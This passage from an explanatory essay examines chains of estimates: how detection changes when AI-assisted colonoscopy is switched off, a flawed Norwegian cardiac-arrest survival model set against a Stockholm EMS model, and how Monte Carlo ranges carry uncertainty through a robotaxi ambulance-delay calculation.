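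Finally, the figure of 45 cancers applies only to examinations without AI, and a clinic that uses AI detects more when it is on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If that gain and the six-point loss without AI are both right, average detection falls only when more than about 57% of examinations take place without AI. But Zhou reports that Budzyń and colleagues suggest AI may look better in trials partly because doctors in the comparison groups had already lost some skill. If those doctors had lost the full six points, the real gain would be 2.1 points, and average detection would fall when more than about a quarter of examinations took place without AI.

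The link between detection and cancer is uncertain even when estimating AI's benefits. Zhou notes that the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against AI-assisted colonoscopy in 2025 because the evidence about its effect on cancer and deaths was so weak. The 45 extra cancers are a good reason to repeat the Polish study with random assignment, but not to switch the AI off.

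### How a model can predict that almost everyone survives

A chain can also fail because of its mathematics. Johansen, Krumsvik and Slettvoll (2026), in *Timing is survival*, estimated how many more people in Norway would survive cardiac arrest if someone called for help sooner, perhaps because a smartwatch had detected a problem. Their formula is:

Survival at time t = S₀ × (1 − r)^(t − t₀)

Here t₀ is a municipality's average response time, S₀ is survival at that time, and r is the share of survivors lost with each minute. The model uses an r of 7% everywhere. In Bergen, where ambulances take 10.2 minutes on average, the model estimates survival at 47.7%. If the call comes ten minutes earlier, the estimate rises to 98.5%.

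Both numbers are far too high. In Japan and Taipei, between 4% and 7% of patients survived. The starting values seem to be the problem, because they match what the formula gives if every patient survives when help arrives instantly:

| Municipality | Average response | 0.93 raised to that number of minutes | Published survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen | 10.2 minutes | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| Tokke | 16.6 minutes | 30.0% | 29.9% |
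| Sørfold | 22.6 minutes | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| Lurøy | 32.8 minutes | 9.3% | 9.2% |

The model appears to contain no information about how many people survive in Bergen. Calling ten minutes earlier cuts the wait to 12 seconds, or 0.2 minutes, and 0.93 raised to the power of 0.2 is about 98.5%.

The model also measures response time from the call, although damage begins when the heart stops. If people in Bergen could call ten minutes sooner after a collapse, they must now be waiting at least ten minutes to call. Help would then arrive at least 20 minutes after the collapse, and survival today would be lower than the model estimates. If they aren't waiting that long, the call would have to come before the collapse, but Johansen and colleagues accept that watches cannot predict a cardiac arrest.

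They fairly describe the work as a proof of concept and a template for others to improve. Anyone who used it for robotaxis would badly overestimate the harm, because at Bergen's starting point a two-minute delay lowers survival by 6.4 percentage points, more than three times the drop calculated for California.

Sund (2013), in *Developing an analytical tool for evaluating EMS system design changes*, built a more careful model to predict the effect of sending fire engines with defibrillators to cardiac arrests alongside ambulances in Stockholm. The model starts with 816 patients a year and removes the 15% whose hearts stopped after the ambulance crew had arrived. It then uses the road network and station locations to estimate what share of residents a crew can reach in each minute. It multiplies each minute's share by the chance that the heart still has a rhythm a shock can correct and by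 the chance that a patient with such a rhythm survives, both taken from the Swedish cardiac arrest register.

This model measures time from the collapse. It allows two minutes before someone calls, 1.5 minutes to handle the call, at least 1.5 minutes for the crew to leave the station and 1.5 minutes to attach the defibrillator. No patient gets a shock in under 6.5 minutes, so the model can't predict near-universal survival by assuming that help arrives at once.

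Sund predicted 26 survivors a year with ambulances alone and 42 with fire engines as well, a gain of 16. When Stockholm tried sending both, survival rose from 4.4% to 6.8%, also about 16 extra survivors a year. The exact match is partly luck. If the earlier comparison group was about as large as the later one, chance alone means the real gain could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 31 survivors a year. Survival may also have been rising already, since earlier studies had put it at 2.3% and then 3.3%. Even so, a model like the Norwegian one would have failed this test.

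Even the Stockholm model depends heavily on an input that nobody had measured well. The company that handles Sweden's emergency calls told Sund that its part of the response might take four minutes on average instead of 1.5. Using four minutes lowers the predicted number of survivors with ambulances alone from 26 to 15, and the gain from adding fire engines from 16 to 9.

The model also provides a check on the robotaxi calculation. In Stockholm, an extra minute means four fewer survivors among about 694 patients, or 0.6 percentage points. Applied to 5.2 patients who each wait two minutes longer, that gives a loss of 0.06 survivors a year, compared with 0.1 in the robotaxi calculation. The two methods use different data and mathematics, so the largest error is probably not in the medical part of the chain.

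### Carrying uncertainty through the chain

Johansen and colleagues used a Monte Carlo simulation, a standard way to study uncertainty, running their model 10,000 times with random noise added to the survival curve. They acknowledge that the noise did not represent uncertainty about any input. Running a model thousands of times makes its result look well tested even if every run contains the same mistake.

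An analyst using the method properly gives each input a range that reflects the evidence for it. A computer draws one value from each range, multiplies the values and records the result. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the range for the answer.

For a simple product there is a shortcut. Suppose the analyst is 95% sure that each input is within some factor k of its estimate, so that k = 3 means between a third of the estimate and three times as much. If the errors are independent and as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by it, then approximately:

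Combined factor = exp √[(ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + …]

For the robotaxis, reasonable factors might be 2 for the number of encounters, 10 for the share that delay a crew, and 3 each for the length of the delay, the share of cardiac arrests and the survival lost per patient. These factors are judgements, but they make the analyst's uncertainty explicit. The combined factor is about 21, which gives a range from 0.005 to 2 fewer survivors a year around the estimate of 0.1. Setting all five inputs to their worst values would give 54 fewer survivors a year, but it is very unlikely that all five guesses are that wrong in the same direction.

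The same formula shows which measurement is worth paying for. If a city measured, to within a factor of 1.2, the share of encounters that delay a crew, the combined factor would fall from 21 to about 8. Measuring the survival lost per patient equally well would reduce it only to about 18. A large new study of cardiac arrests would therefore narrow this estimate less than a few months of ambulance footage would.

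Wide ranges also raise the expected harm in this example, because the true figure can't be more than 0.1 below the estimate but could be 2 above it. Averaged over the whole range, the expected loss is about 0.34 survivors a year, more than three times the result of multiplying the middle estimates. An analyst who calculates expected harm from a best guess for every input will probably get a figure that is too low. With these ranges, the loss also has about a 5% chance of exceeding the 1.3 lives that the cars might save by avoiding crashes.

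Errors in a model's inputs are not always independent. If a company counts every ten-second pause as a delay, the share of encounters with a delay goes up, but the average delay gets shorter. Treating the two inputs as independent would make the range of expected harm too wide, so an analyst should estimate them together, ideally as total minutes lost.

Varying the inputs cannot correct a chain with the wrong structure. Johansen and colleagues took their 7% from studies in which survival fell by between 5% and 12% a minute. If they had varied r across that range, estimated survival in Bergen would have run from 59% to 27%. Even 27% is about seven times the survival rate that Sund's model gives for Stockholm.
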